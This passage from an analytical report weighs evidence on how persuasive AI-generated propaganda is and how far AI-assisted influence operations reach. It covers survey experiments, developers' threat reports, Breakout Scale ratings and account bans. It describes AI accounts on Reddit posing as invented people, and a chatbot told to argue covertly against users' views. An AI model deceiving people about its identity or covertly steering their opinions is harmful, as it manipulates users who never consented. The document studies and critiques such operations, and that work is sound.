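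A network of fake accounts may also be more persuasive if one persona makes a case and another says it has changed its mind. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants changed their attitudes more after seeing another AI agent accept the argument than after seeing it resist. But the participants were following a conversation as part of an experiment, and a casual reader might never notice the second persona.

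There is less evidence from real platforms. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards with messages of up to 100 characters that praised their posts or said they had won a lottery. Many recipients thanked the accounts that looked human, but the awards did not make them post more. Lottery awards from an obvious bot may have made them post less. The messages did not argue for anything, so the experiment is weak evidence about propaganda, but it shows that people can notice a friendly message without changing how much they post.

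### How long the change lasts and what people do

In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the later comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some people again after five to ten months. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An operation trying to influence a vote would therefore do better to reach people shortly before it.

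Models can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. In a separate experiment with a £1 bonus, a model raised about 15 pence more per person for Save the Children than professional canvassers did. The model had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

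The models and prompts that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who did. An operation that wants to fill a rally may therefore need to find sympathisers rather than convert opponents, and its success could go undetected in a survey that measures only opinions.

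### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders can award the commenter a "delta".

The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three types of reply, which the team assigned to posts at random. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their posting history. The third type came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts and a model selected one through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed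 the comments for harmful content.

The accounts often pretended to be particular kinds of people. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after the forum's moderators released them. In 43% of these, the account claimed an identity in the first person, such as being a lawyer or a veteran. All these claims were false because the people did not exist.

According to the abstract, personalised replies earned deltas, which users award for changing their view, 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and the third type 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The researchers ranked the personalised replies above 98% of the forum's experienced users and said that nobody had raised concerns that AI was writing the comments.

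The team informed the moderators in March, after the experiment, and the moderators told users in April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) records a moderator's complaint that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. Reddit banned the accounts and sent the researchers formal legal demands. The university said the researchers themselves had decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The objections were mainly about consent and deception, so the decision not to publish is not evidence that the results were wrong, but outsiders cannot check them properly without a full paper.

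The team commented on 1,061 posts but discarded 583 because users later deleted them. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 70 of the remaining 478 comments earned deltas. Even if no comment on the discarded posts had earned one, the rate would be about 6.6%, more than twice the human rate, so the discarded posts do not explain the whole advantage. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%, though these figures presumably include follow-up replies.

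The reason for the bots' success is less clear. Personalised and generic replies did about equally well, which fits the small effect of personalisation in the survey experiments. The false identities may have helped, but the released comments aren't labelled by type of reply. A delta also requires only that a poster reconsider, and the experiment did not establish whether the change lasted. Most importantly, the posters had asked strangers to change their minds, so their awards are good evidence that a bot can argue convincingly with a willing audience, but much weaker evidence about people who never asked for an argument.

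### Surveys and ordinary exposure

Participants in persuasion experiments agree, usually for pay, to spend several minutes on a topic the researchers chose. They read most of what the model writes, can ask it about their doubts, and report their opinions straight afterwards. Someone scrolling past a fake account's reply, by contrast, has no reason to stop, may read only a few words before moving on, and will hear other views before anyone asks for their own.

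In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's political views. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

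Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), barely distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, more than ten times as much. These effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in opinion on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month.

The gap arose partly because many people never received the message. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. But Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 even among people who received an argument because of the covert instruction. Missed exposure therefore halved the effect, and the remaining difference, a factor of about five, must have arisen because the people who were exposed were persuaded less. The covert passages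 had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and people had often had weeks to forget them.

The comparison with influence operations is imperfect because a fake account can argue openly for its position, whereas this chatbot had to avoid suspicion. But the chatbot also had advantages that a fake account would lack, including users who had used it for weeks and were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. An unknown account's brief replies are unlikely to come closer to the survey results.

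### Small effects in close contests

Small effects can decide close elections, as Velez and colleagues accept, but this depends on the operation reaching a large audience and on the effect lasting until people vote. Suppose a million people vote and the winner leads by 2,000. If an operation persuades one in 100 of the 100,000 voters who see its posts to switch from the leader to the runner-up, 1,000 votes change sides and the lead disappears. If only 10,000 voters see the posts, the same rate of persuasion reduces the lead by just 200. The one-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues and in high-profile elections.

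Repetition might make up for the weakness of each post. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues point out that propagandists could show people many differently worded articles that promote one narrative. The chatbot experiment gives this idea little support. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion received more arguments than the rest but were no more persuaded. However, even they averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations, so the result does not rule out an effect from hundreds of posts by apparently independent people.

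### Comparing like with like

The gap between surveys and ordinary life affects human propaganda too. If both effects in the GPT-3 experiment were a tenth as large under ordinary conditions, the original articles would persuade 2.3% of readers and the generated ones 1.9%, but GPT-3 would still have 83% of the human effect. Premise 3 only compares generated text with human propaganda, so it can be true even if neither persuades many people. The evidence supports the premise well for generated articles that a person has lightly edited or selected.

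The claim that models persuade better than skilled people has good support only for long text conversations. That advantage depends on long replies that few people would read from a stranger, so it probably shrinks more under ordinary conditions than the effect of an article does. No experiment described here shows that brief replies from fake accounts change many minds.

Some operations hold conversations like those in the experiments. The network that Anthropic linked to the MEK used a clone of a real activist's account to talk to his contacts, who already had a reason to listen and reply. A model's persuasiveness might matter much more there than in a public comment thread, although nobody has reported whether the contacts changed their minds.

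## How many people AI-assisted operations reach

Premise 4 is that generated text reaches real audiences. Showing that some real people see such text is easy, but showing that AI increased an operation's reach is much harder, because it requires a count of the operation's audience and a baseline to compare it with.

### The audience in 2016

The most careful count of an influence operation's audience covers one that did not use language models. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied nearly 1,500 Americans who had answered surveys in April and October 2016 and let researchers link their answers to their Twitter accounts. The team identified which posts from Russian accounts could have appeared in each person's feed, including those that other users had shared.

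In the last month of the campaign, the average person could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. That average overstates what most people saw, because 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures. If 4,000 Russian posts a day were split this way among 1,000 users, ten users would get 280 each and the other 990 would get an average of 1.2.

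Exposure to Russian accounts was heaviest among strong Republicans, most of whom would probably have voted for Donald Trump anyway. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

The study covers only Twitter, although the Internet Research Agency also had large followings on Facebook and Instagram. A post that appears in a feed may go unread, and a survey of this size could miss a small effect that would matter only in a very close state. The study is still a useful baseline because it shows that an organisation with hundreds of employees put its posts in front of a great many people, but most of them saw few posts, and most of those who saw many already agreed with them. To make such an operation much more effective, a language model would have to change that pattern, not just supply more posts.

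### The Breakout Scale

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of an operation that used language models. Developers rely instead on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, when he worked for the social network analysis company Graphika. He later joined OpenAI. Investigators use the scale to assess whether an operation's content stayed where the operators put it or "broke out" to new communities, platforms and media. The table illustrates the scale with an invented rumour that a reservoir is contaminated.

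| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Fake accounts on X repeat the rumour to one another |
| 2 | Several platforms without breaking out on any, or several communities on one platform | The operators also post it on Facebook and Telegram, where nobody else shares it |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Parents' groups on Facebook and residents on X start to share it |
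| 4 | Mainstream media outside social media | A regional newspaper reports it |
| 5 | Amplification by celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | A member of parliament repeats it |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The council shuts off the water |

The scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it changes opinions. The rumour would still reach Category 3 if the residents all mocked it as they shared it. The scale also doesn't measure audience size. An article on a news site with forty readers can be Category 4, while a video watched by two million members of one community on one platform stays in Category 1. The numbers are ranks, so a Category 4 operation is not twice as successful as a Category 2 operation.

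These compromises are reasonable because investigators can usually find reposts and press coverage but can't survey the people who saw them. The scale also doesn't account for how the operators made their content, so a high rating is not evidence that AI helped.

### Ratings from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. OpenAI publishes ratings in collections such as *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and in accounts of single operations. Anvilogic, a security company, summarised two of OpenAI's ratings from October 2025. A year later, OpenAI gave one operation a 5 and another a 4, its highest ratings, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026). The table lists 18 rated operations.

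| Category | Operation | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kenyan political tweets | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| 1 | Tech and Tariffs, false claims about leaked ChatGPT data | One platform, little or no engagement | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| 2, low end | VAGue Focus | Several platforms, little sign that real people shared it | OpenAI, June 2025 |
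| 2 | Nine-emdash Line | Limited authentic engagement | Anvilogic, on OpenAI's October 2025 report |
| 2 | Stop News | Modest reach on X, YouTube and TikTok | Anvilogic, on OpenAI's October 2025 report |
| 2 | LKM Company's fake news sites | Own sites and accounts | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| 2 | Malaysian election platform | Several platforms, no authentic communities | Anthropic, September 2026 |
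| 2 | Network linked to the MEK | Own media and amplifier accounts | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| 3 | Invented news in Bangladesh | Videos on several channels and platforms | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| 3 | UAE-linked campaign over Sudan | Several platforms | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| 3 | Iranian state propaganda institutions | Several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | Anthropic, September 2026 |
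| 3, low end | International Burke Institute | Several platforms, some signs of a real audience | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| 3, top end | Fish Food | Wide spread across social media | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| 4, low end | Trolling Stone | Articles on Argentinian news sites | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| 4, low end | No Bell | Articles on African news sites | OpenAI, February 2026 |
| 4 | Radio station in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets | Anthropic, September 2026 |
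| 4 | Bogus Bylines | Articles in small and medium outlets | Johnson, on OpenAI's October 2026 report |
| 5 | Dark Clark | Press coverage, official denials and a politician's response | Johnson, on OpenAI's October 2026 report |

At least one of these ratings looks too high. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because videos matching its output had appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that the content had reached an audience beyond those accounts. Use of several platforms without any breakout is Category 2, and Anthropic put LKM Company's sites in that category for this reason.

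The higher rating would be right if independent people ran some of the channels and had picked up the videos. They may have, since Anthropic could not identify the channels that had published the operation's full output, but that possibility alone does not justify a 3. The same doubt applies to the UAE-linked campaign, because Anthropic based its rating on the number of platforms and described no community outside the campaign that had taken up its content.

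OpenAI had a similar problem with Stop News, a Russian operation aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom. It once placed Stop News in Category 3 because of "partnerships" the operation advertised, but concluded in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) that they were probably fictional. An operation that wants to impress its clients has a strong incentive to invent partners, and doing so can also raise its rating.

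The highest ratings have risen since OpenAI began publishing them. None of the first five operations it reported, in May 2024, scored above 2, and Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) called most of them "feckless". Better models may have brought larger audiences, but investigators may also have become better at tracing content, and the operations differ in much more than their models. Identifying the cause requires looking at how each successful operation found its audience.

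### Six tweets from one prompt

The Fish Food case shows how much the size of a message's audience can depend on the account that posts it. In that case, ChatGPT users linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, generated posts for the network's own accounts. They also generated batches of English comments, which appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not confirm how the comments got from ChatGPT to those accounts.

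On one occasion, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them online, each posted by a different account. The most-seen tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-seen had 57 views and came from an account with 827. The two ratios are:

views: 150,000 / 57 ≈ 2,630

followers: 600,000 / 827 ≈ 725

If views rose in proportion to followers, the larger account's tweet would have had about 41,000 views (57 × 725). It had more than 3.6 times as many. Account size can therefore explain most of the gap. The rest may be because the larger account had more active followers or posted at a better time, X recommended its tweet to strangers, or the wording was better.

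OpenAI concluded that views were more likely to have depended on the number of followers than on the use of AI to write the text. This is plausible, but the comparison can't show whether using AI affected views, because a model wrote all six tweets. Testing that would require randomly assigning generated and human-written text to the same accounts. The two tweets compared also differed in wording and had the most and fewest views of the six, so chance may have widened the gap.

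Nothing in the case suggests that the model increased the account's reach. The account had 600,000 followers and would presumably have posted something else that day if it had not posted this tweet, so the model added to its reach only if the tweet drew more views than the alternative would have. The model may well have saved the operators time.

Follower counts can overstate even the potential audience of an operation. OpenAI found that one X account in the VAGue Focus operation had 17,000 followers. Someone had created it in 2014 under another name, tweeted for three days and then posted nothing more until mid-2024. This pattern is typical of accounts that operators have taken over and repurposed, so its followers may never have chosen to follow the operation and may no longer use X. Views are better evidence of how many people an operation reaches, although one person can view a tweet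 several times.

Fish Food's plans also exceeded its known results. One user asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for covert campaigns in Africa, which included local agents and large events. The most ambitious proposal had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no offline activity that matched the proposals, and no mainstream outlets amplifying the operation's posts.

### Articles in real news outlets

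Three operations reached Category 4 by placing articles on news sites they did not control. This method predates language models, and Russian military intelligence used it when it ran the Inside Syria Media Center. The method deserves the closest attention here because editors choose articles partly for their quality, which a model can improve.

The operation that OpenAI called Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom the Argentinian authorities had arrested. Its users worked from several countries, and one in Pakistan was connected to a company for hire. They used ChatGPT to translate articles about the case from Russian into Argentinian Spanish, write short general news stories for Facebook Pages that posed as local outlets, and generate comments. Most appeared under the operation's own articles. Others appeared under *Rolling Stone* Argentina's posts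 about music and complained about the magazine's coverage of Rudnev.

The operation attracted very little attention on social media, where its Pages typically had a few hundred followers and their posts usually drew fewer than ten engagements. It was rated 4 because of a few articles that appeared on regional news sites. OpenAI could not confirm how the sites came to accept them.

In the No Bell operation, a single ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote long commentaries on African politics. One argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no credible evidence that Godsin existed. Established newspapers, including South Africa's *Sunday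 Independent*, published articles under his name, but the largest Facebook Page that OpenAI examined had about 3,000 followers.

In this case the model wrote the articles, although a manager sent detailed edits in Russian. The user could probably have produced some of them without AI, perhaps with a translator, but more slowly.

The Bogus Bylines operation went furthest with this method. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Iranian users invented seven authors and published almost 100 articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they also used it to write emails offering the articles to editors. Middle East Monitor, a British site,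 published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors and has since taken down their author pages.

Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who helped expose DCWeekly, told NPR that AI had made the language sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that such an operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a model increased an operation's reach. An editor who would reject clumsy English may accept a fluent article, which then reaches that outlet's readers.

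It is much less clear how many people actually saw it. The operation published in only about a dozen outlets, all small or medium-sized, and Johnson reports that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. One outlet was the community section of Daily Kos, an American progressive site, where anyone can post without prior review by staff, so an invented author who posts there has achieved little more than someone who opens a blog. The articles in Middle East Monitor are much better grounds for a Category 4 rating.

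The same users also generated batches of social media comments, and Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated these as Category 2. Comparing the comments with the articles is useful because the same people produced both with the same model. The articles spread further because other people's publications carried them.

Bot Mutiny also reports that, among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed, those that placed content in real outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. If OpenAI measured reach with the Breakout Scale, this is partly true by definition, since publication in a mainstream outlet earns a 4. The pattern would be more informative if it also held for the number of readers, but no developer has published that number for the placed articles.

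Like Iranian and Russian operators, a Chinese operation has used this approach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes long anti-American articles that the operation placed in mainstream Latin American outlets. It was the first time OpenAI had seen a Chinese operator succeed at this in the region.

### A radio station in Bangui

The operation in the Central African Republic could reach people who never saw a post, because its operator worked in the capital, Bangui, for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts on 98.9 FM. The operator supplied topics and talking points and used Claude to write scripts and manage staff. The material appeared to be the work of a local station. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the Wagner Group, a mercenary force.

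Anthropic gave the operation a 4 because the station broadcast its content every day and Telegram channels and local news outlets carried it. The broadcasts alone would be weak grounds for that rating, because the scale tracks the spread of content beyond the place where operators put it, and the operators already controlled this station. The local outlets are better evidence of breakout. So is an arrangement involving places on a Russian training programme for journalists, which helped get the material onto the national broadcaster.

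Wagner created and funded the station in 2017, according to an investigation by All Eyes on Wagner. It therefore had a transmitter, staff and presumably listeners several years before Claude was released. The model may have let one person prepare more material and supervise the staff more closely, but it didn't give the station its audience. Without Claude, the same people would probably have heard pro-Russian scripts written by someone else.

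Anthropic similarly found that most of the content in its cases drew little or no authentic engagement. It found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content on FM, satellite and shortwave radio and on global television.

### Dark Clark

Dark Clark is the first operation that OpenAI has placed in Category 5. It originated in Russia and targeted several Latin American countries, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. It is named after Mia Clark, an invented person who supposedly ran a research institute.

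The highest rating in OpenAI's reports, Category 5, seems to depend on an email sent to schools in Peru. The operators said that in May 2026 they had posed as the regional education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. NPR attributes the rating to this response, which fits the scale's definition of Category 5. The operation did not reach Category 6 because the ban was only a suggestion.

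Johnson gives more weight to the fact-checks and official denials that the operation provoked. During protests in Bolivia, it released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied the claim. A denial shows that officials thought enough people might believe a story to justify a response, but it also spreads the story to people who had not heard it.

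The operators mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* separately covers their internal reports, which they had the model write to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI did not see its models creating campaign content in most cases. The operators also used ChatGPT to translate and edit material (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). They generated some fakes with AI, but NPR describes these as a minority of the workload.

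The operation with the highest rating is therefore one of the weakest examples of AI extending an operation's reach. The deception worked because teachers trusted the education authority. If the operators had written their reports by hand, a school could still have received the email and held the event, and the Polish politician could still have objected to it. AI translation may have helped the operators sound like Peruvian officials, but a Spanish speaker could have done the same for one email.

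The story of the email comes partly from the operators. Investigators can confirm that the school event, the press reports and the politician's response took place, but this does not establish that the email caused the event. OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for other events they had nothing to do with, and it warned against taking their claims of impact at face value. Lautman reports that they also claimed credit for a false story about Argentina's president buying Cartier collars for his dogs, which investigators had previously linked to Politology. That claim could be true if the two groups overlap, but OpenAI could not determine whether they do.

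### Two front organisations

Dark Clark's institute, the Social Research Center, was a more substantial front organisation than most. It hired salaried researchers in Latin America and gave them assignments, and they apparently did not know that their employers were Russian. Lautman reports that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them original research. Experts have less reason to suspect a real researcher who asks for an interview than an anonymous account, and a language model cannot easily replace that credibility.

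The International Burke Institute, a much weaker imitation, claimed to be a think tank in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

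The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute. They did not use it for the articles, some of which seem to have been translated from a Slavic language with ordinary machine translation. One referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. A language model would probably have written "traffic light coalition", the usual English phrase, so the operators could have got more help from AI than they did.

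The posts typically had few views, and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers. The operation's Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the whole operation at the low end of Category 3 and thought that what the operators had built mattered more than the audience they had reached. This may be right, since a convincing institute could be useful later, but it would add to the operation's reach only once someone used it.

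### Whether better production finds more readers

Before these operations, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that people were overestimating the effect of generative AI on misinformation. They expected a larger supply to have little effect because misinformation was already plentiful and most people consumed little of it, since they did not seek it out. They expected little effect from better quality because producers could already make convincing fakes and often found crude ones sufficient. They also doubted that personalised messages would do much more harm, because generating a tailored message does not deliver it to the right person and the evidence that tailoring works was thin.

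Most of the cases since then support the argument about quantity. LKM Company published thousands of articles in about 20 languages and stayed in Category 2. Fish Food reached its audience through existing accounts, and the radio station reached its audience through its transmitter. The 2016 baseline also fits, since exposure was concentrated among people who were already sympathetic.

The argument about quality is less secure, because it works best when ordinary readers choose what to read. Better text can increase reach when a few people decide what a larger audience sees. Bogus Bylines, for example, needed only a few editors to accept its articles, and they seem to have cared about the writing. Readers of Middle East Monitor could then come across an invented author without looking for Iranian propaganda.

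Writing in October 2026, DiResta emphasises the improvement in quantity and quality more than Simon, Altay and Mercier do. The two positions are compatible, because DiResta also leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

They disagree about how much to infer from the improvement. A state outlet that already has viewers could use a model to make its programmes more persuasive or cover more countries, and its effect might grow even if its reach did not. The sceptics' argument is well supported for fake accounts and unknown websites, but it applies less to propagandists who own a broadcaster or can get an editor to publish their material.

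The US midterm elections of November 2026 could eventually provide a better test. No study yet seems to have measured how many voters saw AI-assisted operations during the campaign. Such research can take years; Eady and colleagues published their results more than six years after the election they studied. Bogus Bylines covered American politics, but less than it covered the war, and its rating does not measure how many voters it reached. The lack of a known success in November is therefore only weak evidence that no operation succeeded.

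### Biases in threat reports

Nearly all the evidence on reach comes from developers, who choose which cases to publish, so the proportion of high ratings in the table doesn't show how often operations succeed. Anthropic says its cases are notable and novel examples, not typical misuse. Suppose 10 out of 100 operations find a real audience, and a developer publishes all 10 of them but only 10 of the other 90. Half the operations in its reports would have real audiences, although the true share is 10%.

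Developers also publish cases for reasons other than reach. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes the campaign against data centres as significant because the operators were testing arguments against AI infrastructure, not because they seemed to have shifted opinion. Developers have an interest in both low and high ratings. A low rating suggests that their products do little harm, while a high one suggests that their investigators do important work. Outsiders can't tell how much either interest affects the ratings.

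A developer also sees only what happens on its own models. OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to the operator behind A2Z, one of OpenAI's own earlier cases, and described this as an example of operators moving between models. The user behind No Bell also worked with images that Google's Gemini seems to have generated. If a developer finds ten posts from its model, they may be a small part of a campaign whose other posts were produced elsewhere. Operators who run open-weight models may never appear in these reports.

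Investigators then have to find the content online, often by searching for matching text, which fails when operators rewrite what the model wrote. The search may also come too late, as with the campaign against Japan's prime minister, where platforms had apparently already removed many of the accounts. Both problems make reach look smaller than it was. Careless operators are also probably easier to catch, and if they are worse at finding an audience, the known cases will understate the reach of AI-assisted operations in general.

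Early bans have a similar effect. Anthropic stopped LKM Company before the network had built an authentic audience, so its rating of 2 does not show that the network would have stayed small without the ban. Low ratings may therefore result partly from the enforcement that premise 5 is about, and it would be a mistake to count them as proof both that enforcement works and that it is unnecessary.

Operators' boasts, like those of Dark Clark and Stop News, can make an operation's reach seem larger than it is. A developer can see these claims in its users' requests long before it can check them, and sometimes it can never check them.

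The ratings that deserve the most confidence rest on evidence outsiders can examine, such as a newspaper article or a politician's public statement. Readers can check that Middle East Monitor published articles under invented authors' names, but they have to trust OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT polished the articles. Nobody has reported how many people read them.

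## Refusals, account bans and detection

Premise 5 is that developers' rules and detection do not stop AI-assisted influence operations. A developer can stop an operator from using the developer's own model, but it cannot by itself make the operator give up AI or abandon the operation. Whether the premise is true therefore also depends on what social media platforms and outside researchers do.

### Four points of control

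A model can decline a request, its developer can ban the account, a social media platform can remove the network, and outside researchers can expose it. Different evidence is available at each point.

| Point of control | Visible | Not visible |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines | The request and the conversation so far | Who will publish the text, and what the same person has asked elsewhere |
| The developer bans the account | Requests over weeks or months, uploaded documents, signs of the user's location | What readers do with the published content, and work on other companies' models |
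| The platform removes the network | Logins, creation dates, contact between accounts | The requests that produced the posts, and activity on other platforms |
| Researchers expose the operation | Public posts and websites, across many platforms | Private account data and requests to models |

No single investigator sees a whole operation, so investigators often depend on one another. After a lead from Meta, OpenAI began investigating No Bell, the operation that published articles by the fictitious Dr Godsin, and Meta banned the operation's Facebook Pages. Anthropic found the operator at the radio station in Bangui after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner.

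An influence operation that loses its chatbot accounts can keep running on social media. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind Nine-emdash Line, an operation from China that attacked Vietnam and the Philippine president, among other targets. Part of its network kept posting on X, where the Philippine news site Philstar independently discovered it.

A refusal can matter even when the rest of an operation continues. In Bangui, Claude refused to name real people as militants in material meant to provoke the security forces to act against them. The operator switched to claims from anonymous sources and the station's propaganda continued, but the refusal may have protected the people the operator wanted to name.

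Researchers cannot close accounts, but publicity may change what operators do. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, found that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI published reports on it. The operators may have feared being recognised, or they may have changed their format, since they were also starting to make videos with other companies' tools.

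### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister that month. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China.

The user already had a plan in six parts. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi, and pose as foreign residents to send Japanese politicians complaints about her stance on immigration. They would stir up discontent over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right sympathies, and use anger at American tariffs to draw attention away from relations with China. They would also spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped asking.

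At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered five of the six themes, leaving out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. It also listed hashtags they had launched, including one meaning "right-wing symbiont".

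OpenAI searched for that hashtag and found it in posts from late October onwards on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing artwork. It appeared beside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effect of tariffs on Japanese farming. In November, accounts posting the same memes used a new version of the hashtag in more idiomatic Japanese. OpenAI did not think its models had generated any of this material.

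Hardly anyone saw the operation's posts. No YouTube video that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. The tweets typically had no engagement. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. The surviving posts may therefore understate the audience, though accounts that lasted only a few days had little time to gain followers.

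Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) attributes the claim of a refusal to OpenAI. The company's records are the only direct evidence, since outsiders can look up the hashtags but cannot read the conversation.

The refusal seems to have achieved little by itself. ChatGPT withheld advice from someone who already had a detailed plan, and the operators then carried out most of it. The refusal delayed them by about two weeks at most, if at all. ChatGPT might have suggested the more idiomatic hashtag from the start, but better Japanese would not have helped much if platforms were deleting the accounts. Operations that did use ChatGPT, such as Nine-emdash Line, also drew minimal engagement, so the tiny audience isn't evidence that the refusal worked.

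The user's return was more useful, because the status report gave OpenAI a rare hashtag to search for. If OpenAI had banned the account in mid-October, it would have missed that report. But leaving the account open also meant that ChatGPT edited the user's other reports on a programme that harassed dissidents. OpenAI does not say that it left the account open on purpose.

### China's "cyber special operations"

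The user called this wider programme "cyber special operations". One report claimed that 300 operators worked on it in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The reports described thousands of accounts, more than 100 tactics, and activity on over 300 foreign platforms as well as Chinese ones.

The teams reportedly used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and paperwork, mostly with models they ran themselves. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this.

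Most of the public posts drew little engagement. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments.

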